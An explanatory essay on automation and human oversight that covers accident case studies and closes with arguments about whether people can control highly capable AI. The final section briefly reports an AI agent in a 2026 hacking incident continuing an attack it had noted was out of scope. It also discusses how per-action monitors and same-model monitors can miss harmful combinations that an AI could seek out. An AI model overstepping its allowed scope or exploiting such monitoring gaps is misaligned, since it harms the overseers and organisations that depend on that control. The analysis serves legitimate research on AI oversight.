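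Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had presented this study alongside three others. In one, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power while operators watched and helped when something failed. The researchers and plant experts looked for moments when operators had lost track of the process. They picked out 17 of 144 cases as possible examples, but concluded after a closer look that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, awareness or the response to failures. However, most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed operators in crews.

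The remaining study raises a doubt about the whole scale. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic plant scenarios by how automated they were, using counts and running times of the automatic devices. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any ranking. Some airlines had a similar problem. They first told pilots to think in terms of fixed levels, then dropped the idea because pilots combine the functions of an autopilot in too many ways. Designers can make only limited use of a rule that relates performance to the level of automation if they can't tell which of two arrangements is more automated.

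Other studies outside the simplest laboratory tasks are more favourable to automation than the lumberjack effect would suggest. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, used a complex control task and found that people felt less loaded as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior, and engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partly automated and manual driving. So automation doesn't always relieve its supervisor, perhaps because watching the car and the road takes as much effort as steering.

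### Displays that show physical constraints

A better display may help supervisors keep track of a process. In ecological interface design, which Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed, the display shows both the readings and the physical laws that connect them.

Suppose sensors show 10 litres a minute entering a tank and 10 leaving, but its contents falling by 2 litres a minute. Each reading may be within its normal range, so no alarm sounds. An ecological display might draw the two flows and the level so that equal flows line up with a steady level. The operator would then see that the level doesn't match the flows, so either the tank has a leak or a sensor is wrong. The designer doesn't need to have foreseen the leak, because any leak breaks the same rule, that the contents change by the difference between inflow and outflow. The display could also help operators avoid the common mistake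 of expecting the level to rise and fall with the inflow.

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured these displays, and Jamieson's test with professional operators in a full-scale simulator agreed with many of their findings. The nuclear industry had still not widely adopted the approach by 2008, partly because there were so few realistic tests. Onnasch and colleagues found no pattern in their 18 experiments of better displays reducing the harm from automation failures, but they did not take this as evidence against the displays because they had so few experiments. An ecological display also needs a sensor for every important flow. If the tank has a second outlet that nobody measures, normal use of it will look like a leak.

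Other displays show what the automation itself is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped operators when the automation controlled single components, such as valves or pumps, but not in a third experiment, in which it carried out whole procedures. To understand automation that follows a long plan, operators may need to know which step it has reached and why, which is harder to show than the position of a valve.

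Bainbridge warned that operators may learn little about a process from a display so good that it requires little thought, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it. A display that is ideal for normal running can also hide the start of an abnormal event.

### Sharing the work differently over time

Adaptive automation moves tasks between the person and the computer as conditions change. For example, the computer might take over the fuel system when a pilot is busy and hand it back later. In principle, this reduces the pilot's workload when it is too high and still keeps the pilot in practice.

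Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1992 with another group of 24 people, using the same simulated tasks. Participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one automated for ten minutes, then went back to doing everything by hand, and repeated the cycle four times. They steered and monitored the gauges better when another task was automated, and their performance showed no lasting harm when they returned to manual control. But the benefit shrank with practice, and they did not supervise the automated task very closely. They noticed half of the deliberate deviations in automatic steering and only a quarter of those in fuel management.

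Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to steer, so the experiment can't show that adaptive automation prevents the loss of skill over months or years. Frequent changes also risk confusing operators. Bainbridge warned that operators must know which tasks the computer is handling, or the same confusion will arise as in a human team where nobody knows who is responsible. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) adds that automation can harm overall performance if it only makes an operator's work more diffuse.

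The complacency experiments suggest that making the automation less consistent would be an easier way to keep people watching it. Bainbridge had already advised against deliberately increasing the rate of failures, because operators would then stop trusting the system. An alternative is to give people the controls temporarily, without simulating a failure.

### Practice by hand

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impossible. A crude simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

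The skills people should practise depend on which ones they lose. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

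These results support only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected the fine timing of manual control to deteriorate, but these pilots had mostly kept it and had lost more of their grasp of the situation. An airline that follows her advice should therefore make pilots navigate and diagnose faults without help, as well as steer. The study had only 16 pilots and no comparison group who had never used automation, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost to automation or how many hours of practice would restore it.

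Instructors also can't program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge suggested training operators on rare faults that the instructor knows about but they do not, so that they learn general ways of investigating a problem instead of a fixed response to each alarm. She considered it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. This training is expensive, and plants need it most when their automation works so well that operators almost never have to step in.

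## Accidents in which operators or controllers had the wrong model

Official investigators have reconstructed several accidents in which a person or a program kept correcting a machine for a condition it wasn't in. In each case an important signal was missing, or nobody acted on it. The time available to notice the mistake ranged from more than two hours at a nuclear plant to less than 90 seconds on the Spanish grid.

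### Three Mile Island

The reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania kept their cooling water from boiling by holding it under high pressure. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a turbine at the second reactor shut down, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut down too. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and drained cooling water for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

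A lamp on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the lamp showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not the valve's position.

The operators made a second, more damaging mistake by judging how much water was in the cooling circuit from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. This works in normal operation, but the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, and as the pressure fell, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank. The level rose while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically, and the operators, afraid of overfilling the circuit, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The President's Commission concluded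 that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve open.

The control room displayed the reactor's pressure and temperature, which together meant that the water was turning to steam, but no instrument showed this directly. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind.

The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. There too, the level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and the leak ended after about 20 minutes when a backup valve closed. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send out clear instructions, but it sent no new ones.

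### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls. The French accident investigation bureau's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) traces the accident to ice crystals that probably blocked the tubes used to measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling.

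One copilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It fell nose-high, at more than 10,000 feet a minute by the end. The airspeed readings had recovered after about a minute. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the aircraft went from cruise to the ocean within four and a half minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

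Nobody knows exactly what the copilots believed. One remarked that they seemed to be going at a crazy speed, so he may have taken the noise of the stall for flying too fast. The aircraft measured the angle at which the air met its wings but did not display it to the pilots. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the computers rejected the angle readings when the measured airspeed was very low. This meant that for part of the fall, the wrong action silenced the warning. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the airspeed rose and the warning came back.

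After hours of watching an autopilot, the copilots had to take over with about a minute left before the stall. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of takeover.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In the 737 MAX crashes, the wrong model was in the software. Boeing had added a function called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. If a vane on the nose indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the tail's horizontal surface to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two vanes at a time.

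On 29 October 2018, one angle-of-attack vane on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to stalling, though it was flying normally. The pilots used a switch to bring the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times. Their manuals did not mention MCAS. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

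A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad vane the day before. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they only had to understand that the electric motor moving the tail surface was running when it shouldn't. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched the motor off and landed safely.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to respond if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. One angle-of-attack vane read about 75 degrees while the other read about 15, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tail surface, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the surface by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

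Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted movement within about four seconds. A pilot who expected the movement could plausibly react that quickly, but the false reading also set off other warnings that the crew had to deal with. The redesigned MCAS compares the two vanes and switches itself off if they disagree. Comparing two vanes can't show which one is wrong, but switching MCAS off is enough because the aircraft can fly without it.

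### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

Knight had installed new code on SMARS's servers over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders with no feedback about whether it had already filled them. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were full, but this never reached SMARS.

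In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error in the old function, but the e-mails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later that morning, senior staff could see a large position building up in one account, but not where it came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

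The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop trading. Knight was adding an average of about $2.5 million to its positions every second that morning. An automatic limit could have stopped the program almost at once, even if no one knew what was wrong with it.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because the voltage was too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between a grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators and coils can lower the voltage by absorbing it.

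Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. If such a plant halved its output, it also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already rising. This rule did little harm in normal conditions, but when many plants cut their output at once, the drop in absorption pushed the voltage up.

The grid had begun to oscillate half an hour before the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final expert report, describes how operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages were below 420 kilovolts, within the normal range, but voltages then began to rise again.

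ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European grid operators' association, gives the sequence. At 12:32:57, plants near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16, and 928 more a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first loss, the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

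Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58 percent of that capacity was connected at 12:32. They had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and didn't have time to reconnect them, which had to be done by hand. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and notes that software for checking grid security often runs only every 5 or 10 minutes. Two Spanish utilities paid for the review, so they had an interest in its findings about the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica denies any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

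The operators had no reliable indication of how close the plants were to disconnecting. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and operators could barely monitor small rooftop solar systems. Even the rules left little margin, since Spain let voltages reach 435 kilovolts at times, while some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage.

The automatic emergency system also had the wrong model. It was designed for a shortage of generation and worked as designed, cutting off customers to reduce demand. But lower demand leaves lines more lightly loaded, which can raise the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes calculating in advance whether the next event could push any plant past its disconnection voltage before the controls respond. On simulated grids, the method caught every event that led to further disconnections, but on a real grid it would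 depend on knowing the plants' true settings.

### What would have been enough

In most of these accidents, someone could probably have prevented the disaster without a correct diagnosis:

| Accident | Time to act | What would probably have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | More than two hours | Leaving the emergency pumps running |
| Air France 447 | About a minute before the stall | Holding standard settings for nose angle and thrust |
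| Lion Air 610 | About 12 minutes | Switching off the motor that moved the tail surface |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | An automatic limit on positions |
| Iberian blackout | Less than 90 seconds | More automatic voltage control |

Simple models are usually enough, so these accidents don't just show that operators need more detailed ones. The pressurizer level was a good guide for years, and crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. Investigators study the cases in which a simple model failed and rarely count the far more numerous ones in which it worked.

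These remedies are easier to see in hindsight. The operators at Three Mile Island throttled the pumps because overfilling the circuit is a hazard in other circumstances. Even with a simple rule, someone must decide when it applies, or a machine must apply it automatically.

### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have such accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another with little slack or chance to pause. When a system has both properties, small faults will occasionally combine faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow thought no organisation could both give people on the spot the freedom to investigate, which complexity requires, and impose the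 strict central instructions that tight coupling requires. Extra safety devices may not help because they add more parts that can interact.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered that some organisations do provide both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which had few serious accidents despite hazardous work. On a carrier, the crew sets aside the normal hierarchy when something goes wrong, and even junior sailors can stop a landing if they see a hazard. These organisations also train constantly and reward people for reporting their own mistakes. Such habits should prevent failures like those involving Knight's unread e-mails and the warning after Davis-Besse. But the researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they couldn't easily tell whether habits or luck explained those records.

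The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal had an excellent safety record, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm there triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

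Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In her account, every controller, human or automatic, has a process model, which is its picture of the machine's state and how the machine responds. When that picture is wrong, the controller may fail to act when it should, take a harmful action, act too early or too late, or stop too soon. For example, the Three Mile Island operators cut off the cooling too soon, and MCAS took a harmful action. This can happen without any part breaking, as it did with Spain's emergency system. Leveson also considers the managers and regulators whose decisions affect what a controller can see and do.

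### Telling the explanations apart

Describing past accidents can't settle the dispute. Almost any accident fits Leveson's scheme in hindsight, since harm that nobody prevented counts by definition as uncontrolled. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because a long safe period is consistent with accidents being inevitable but rare.

The President's Commission also called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", but unlike Perrow, it attributed this to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, all of which people could improve.

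Accident rates before and after such improvements are better evidence. US power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and they have since run for more than 4,000 without another core melt. If the risk had stayed at one in 400 per reactor-year, the probability of no core melt in that time would be less than one in 20,000. An estimate based on one accident is very rough, but even at a risk of one in 1,000 the probability would be about 2 percent. Because the reactors are still complex and tightly coupled, this record suggests that changes in training, equipment and management can greatly reduce the rate.

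Comparing plants that had the same fault but different instruments would test Leveson's account more directly. A reader commenting on a post by Devanney cites an official report that operators at the Beznau plant in Switzerland found the same kind of stuck valve in about three minutes, because their control room showed its actual position. If that is right, one sensor made most of the difference, though a single comparison can't rule out better training.

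A stronger test would be to have one team analyse new designs with Leveson's method and another with older methods. Her account would gain support if her method predicted more of the accidents that later happened, without many more false alarms. To test their account, the high-reliability researchers would need to pick organisations by their habits before anyone knew their accident records.

Perrow's view implies that the worst accidents should come from combinations nobody had reason to expect, but the Iberian blackout and the MCAS crashes look more like known problems that nobody fixed in time. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind, yet the expert panel found root causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants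 and was waiting for approval to change the rules. Similarly, a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty vane. These warnings don't prove that the accidents were easy to foresee, because organisations also get many warnings about problems that never cause an accident. Perrow's point about coupling fits the blackout better, because once the cascade had begun, no organisation could have worked out a response in 22 seconds.

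### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis show that a controller can do very well on average and still have the wrong model of particular situations. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that, on trips with no human driver, its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than cars driven by people.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all state freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It said the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless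 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The problem had occurred before. Potter writes that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and reported that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It recalled its cars in June and, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, returned to freeways in July.

Both the safety figure and the ban can be justified. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, so most of the miles behind the safety figure were probably on city streets, and the average may be a poor guide to freeway safety. When the rides began, one of its chief executives said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Injury statistics also don't count a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone. Because the cars run the same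 software, they can make the same mistake, which may be why three of them entered the same closure. But banning all of them from city streets as well would probably cause more injuries if people made the same trips in ordinary cars.

### Interlocks and circuit breakers

California's ban restricts the machine to conditions that its model seems to handle. An interlock restricts a machine automatically, by making an action impossible unless a condition holds. The interlock on a microwave oven keeps it from running with its door open.

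In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that cut off the beam if the settings were unsafe, but the designers of the Therac-25 removed them and relied on software. Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated, reported that the Therac-20 had one of the same software faults. With the interlocks in place, that fault had only blown fuses.

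Ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver's breath contains alcohol, have been tested in larger studies. In a 2011 review of 15 studies, drivers with the device had about two-thirds fewer repeat arrests for drink-driving than drivers without it. The difference disappeared once the device was removed, so interlocks seem to block drink-driving without changing the driver.

But protective devices can also cause accidents. The Spanish plants disconnected to protect their own equipment from high voltage, which raised the voltage on the rest of the grid. MCAS was also a protective device, meant to keep pilots away from a stall. An interlock therefore depends on an accurate sensor and a correct model of what is dangerous.

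Circuit breakers slow a market down by halting trading when prices move too far. In the US, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends it for the day. The best evidence that a pause can help comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An exchange's system halted trading in the main share-index futures for five seconds, after which their price stopped falling and began to recover. But the pause didn't cover individual shares, some of which later traded for a cent.

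Halts can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a halt at 5 percent and a full closure at 7 percent. On the fourth trading day under the rule, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators abandoned the scheme. The limits were so close together that the first halt may have encouraged people to sell before the second. For most halts, nobody knows how prices would have moved without them, so their overall benefit is uncertain.

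The case for limiting a single firm's program is stronger, because the limit only has to stop that program. US rules already required brokers to have automatic limits when Knight's program went out of control. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under those rules against Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty.

A pause also helps only if the machine is safe when it stops. A trading program can halt, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a power grid that stops has already failed. At Three Mile Island, the nuclear chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the fuel kept producing heat from radioactive decay and needed cooling water for days.

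## Arguments that people cannot control highly capable AI

An automatic limit could have stopped Knight's trading program before anyone understood what was wrong with it. Some writers argue that no limit would hold a sufficiently capable AI, and a few say they have proved it. Their main concern is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best people at almost everything. Aguirre (2023) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that such systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than any group of humans.

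### What "loss of control" means

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys definitions of loss of control, most of which describe a failure to constrain an AI system. In some, human oversight fails to hold back an autonomous system, perhaps with catastrophic results. In others, the system operates outside human control or actively undermines it. A few writers describe a gradual loss, in which people have less and less influence over the economy, culture and the state.

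A 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is a small example of failed constraint. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an investigation of it by the evaluation group METR. One AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

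Chin and colleagues define control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also need some action, so nobody controls the sunrise, however punctual it is. Whoever is in control, whether a person, a company or a country, must meet four requirements:

- They can set goals, and change them when they fail.
- They have a working control loop, which senses the situation, decides what to do and intervenes.
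- They have requisite variety, meaning enough power, speed and reach to deal with disturbances. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year does not.
- The goals of the parts fit those of the whole. A delivery company, for instance, needs drivers who are trying to arrive on time.

By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court could receive so much fake evidence made with AI that its judges could no longer reliably reach sound verdicts. Chin and colleagues conclude that systems far below superintelligence can cause loss of control, and that such losses have happened for a long time. People might also keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling every AI.

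This definition includes the choice of goals, which Ashby left out. But it is so broad that a court overwhelmed by ordinary paperwork has also lost control. Losses of this kind already happen, but they are weak evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligence. The four arguments below are about the narrower question of whether people can constrain an AI.

### More actions than the overseers have responses

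Ashby's law of requisite variety is the basis of one argument:

1. A controller needs at least as many responses as the controlled system has possible actions.
2. A highly capable AI has far more possible actions than its overseers have responses.
3. Therefore its overseers cannot control it.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) presents as a theorem that "complete control" requires the controller to have at least as much variety as its environment, which is close to the opening premise. Ashby's proof supports this claim only if every action needs its own response and only one outcome is acceptable.

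Suppose an AI can send a million different commands to a chemical plant, all equally likely, and 10,000 of them would cause a leak. An overseer who wants to prevent leaks needs only two responses, "allow" and "block". Identifying each command would take about 20 bits of information, but knowing whether it would cause a leak takes only about 0.08 bits on average. Those 0.08 bits may still be very hard to get, because someone has to work out what a command will do, and Ashby's law doesn't measure that difficulty.

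A controller only has to respond to differences that affect the essential variables, but overseers can't do this if they don't recognise those differences. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives an example with two AI agents in one company. One is allowed to read confidential information about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. If the information passes from the first agent to the second, the company may have broken the law, but a monitor that checks actions one at a time will approve both agents' actions. Unlike a physical disturbance such as a draught, an AI with a harmful goal could deliberately look for combinations like this.

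Overseers can also use machines to increase their own variety, as Ashby's mechanics did with air conditioners. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and five reviewers can each check 400 actions a day. They can check only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions, so they need software to pick out the 2 percent most in need of review. This approach fails if the software makes the same mistakes as the agents. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) cites reviews warning that agents built on the same underlying model tend to fail together. A monitor built on that model may miss the failures that the reviewers most need to see.

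Speed makes such mistakes harder to correct, as Wiener warned. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* compares the overseer to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. If the executive checks the monitoring software once a week, as the executive experiences time, about a year passes at the company between checks.

Finally, designers can restrict the AI, for example by letting it send only commands from an approved list. This works as long as the restriction has no gaps, but the agents in the hacking incident used a gap to reach outside systems. Restrictions also make an AI less useful, so a company that fears its competitors has a reason to loosen them.

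The variety argument therefore doesn't prove that control is impossible, but it shows that an AI would be hard to control if nobody could restrict it and it could disguise harmful actions as harmless ones.

### Ashby's law in governance papers

Recent papers on governing AI differ in how much they claim Ashby's law proves. Janssen uses it to argue that a single audit is the wrong kind of oversight for agents that keep choosing new courses of action, and calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The conclusion is sensible, but the example of the thermostat that takes one reading a year supports it equally well. Chin and colleagues also use the law informally, as a reminder that a controller may lack power, speed or reach.

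Telukunta and colleagues go further, arguing from the law of requisite variety that unaided human oversight "fails structurally". They turn the law into a test for certifying companies, which requires that the variety of the human overseers, multiplied by the gain from their tools, at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They add that only systems that satisfy requisite variety can make the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act "real rather than ceremonial".

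The result of this test depends on how someone counts behaviours. If a customer service agent can word the same apology in 10,000 ways, an inspector could count 10,000 behaviours or one. The company might fail on the first count and pass on the second, though its customers would be equally safe. Passing also would not show that the overseers choose the right responses. The inequality may help show whether reviewers have too much to read, but it is a poor basis for certifying that a system is safe.

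### Moves that nobody can foresee

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.
4. Therefore no person can accurately predict its decisions.

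The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made a similar point in 1993. He wrote that science fiction writers who tried to imagine a future with such machines felt "an opaque wall" in front of them.

Yampolskiy's proof rules out predicting every decision a superintelligence makes, but not predicting most of them. A person who predicts 999 decisions in a thousand has still not matched the superintelligence. People can also predict a program's decisions without being clever, by running a copy of it on the same inputs. An overseer can use such a prediction even if, as Yampolskiy could object, the computer is the one making it. The difficulty is getting a faster computer and inputs that match what the AI will encounter.

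The usual reply to the argument is that people can predict a result without predicting the moves. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 percent. A spectator with a 50 percent chance of guessing each of that player's moves would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing 40 in a row. Yampolskiy accepts that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could predict its results without predicting its moves. He also quotes a discussion of "Vingean uncertainty", in which observers of a more capable agent become less sure of its actions but more sure of the final result.

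Predicting that a chess computer will win does little to help its opponent. Observers can predict the result of an agent's actions only if they know its goal, and if the goal is wrong, a more capable agent will reach the bad result more reliably. Yampolskiy points out that even a good goal can be reached in countless ways, most of which have harmful side effects. Deep Blue's developers didn't have to worry about side effects because the computer could only choose legal moves.

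The rules of chess limit a player's moves even when no one can predict how the game will go. Overseers could look for similar limits on an AI, and Yampolskiy's proof does not rule them out. But it casts doubt on oversight that relies on a person working out what each plan will lead to before approving it.

Limits also have a weakness, which Yampolskiy discusses as strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent may know facts that people don't and use them in ways people wouldn't recognise even if they saw the plan. A tenth-century jailer trying to stop a prisoner from sending messages would search for letters but not for a radio. A list of forbidden actions likewise omits methods that its writers don't know exist. Thick stone walls might block the radio too, although the jailer would not know why. Limits that block whole classes of effects should therefore hold up better than lists against a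 far more capable agent, but nobody can be sure that they cover everything.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" permanently impossible, though he still thinks people can make AI safer. Complete safety is probably impossible for AI, as it is for other machines such as cars and water heaters.

### Programs that nobody can check

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, base their argument on the theory of computation:

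1. No method can tell, for every program, whether it will do harm. The proof is the earlier one about the OPEN command, with harm in place of opening a valve.
2. A superintelligence could run any program.
3. Therefore no method can always tell whether a superintelligence will do harm.

The proof is correct, but under its definition of containment, a strategy must stop the AI whenever it would do harm and allow it to act whenever it would not. Switching the AI off permanently would prevent harm but would not meet this definition, and neither would a cautious checker that rejects every doubtful program. The proof rules out only a checker that never wrongly allows or wrongly stops the AI.

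Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* sets a similar standard, defining complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it is safe in all possible scenarios. By that standard, nobody completely controls even a water bath. Haider's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the definition, is to give up on perfect containment and work on reducing risks to a manageable level.

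The proof also covers arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose which programs to build. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building AI that always halts, so that questions about its behaviour have computable answers. Such an AI may still be unsafe, but its developers can find that out before using it.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They wrote that formal checking works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. In their view, an AI that helps with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in this way, because it needs a general programming language and takes the state of the world as its input.

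But people can leave a program unrestricted and still require its output to pass a simple check. A proof assistant, for example, can check a mathematical proof line by line, however strange the program that found it. People can then use the proof without knowing anything else about the program, provided they use none of its other output. This works because mathematicians have defined exactly what a valid proof is. Nobody has defined as exactly what it means for a plan to handle an epidemic without harming anyone, so the objection by Alfonseca and colleagues still applies to the problems they had in mind.

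Their own example shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, but that doing so can take decades. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No method can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2016 about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the last of them with a computer-checked proof that no program of that size beats the record holder, which had been discovered 35 years earlier.

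For existing AI, the amount of computation needed is a more immediate obstacle than undecidability. Großmann collects several results on this. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Most language models are transformers, and for one kind of transformer, the memory needed for a check can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann notes that these are worst cases and that some restricted systems may be easy to check. However, companies have trained today's large models to perform well, not to be easy to check, so proposals to build checkable AI mostly concern systems that don't exist yet.

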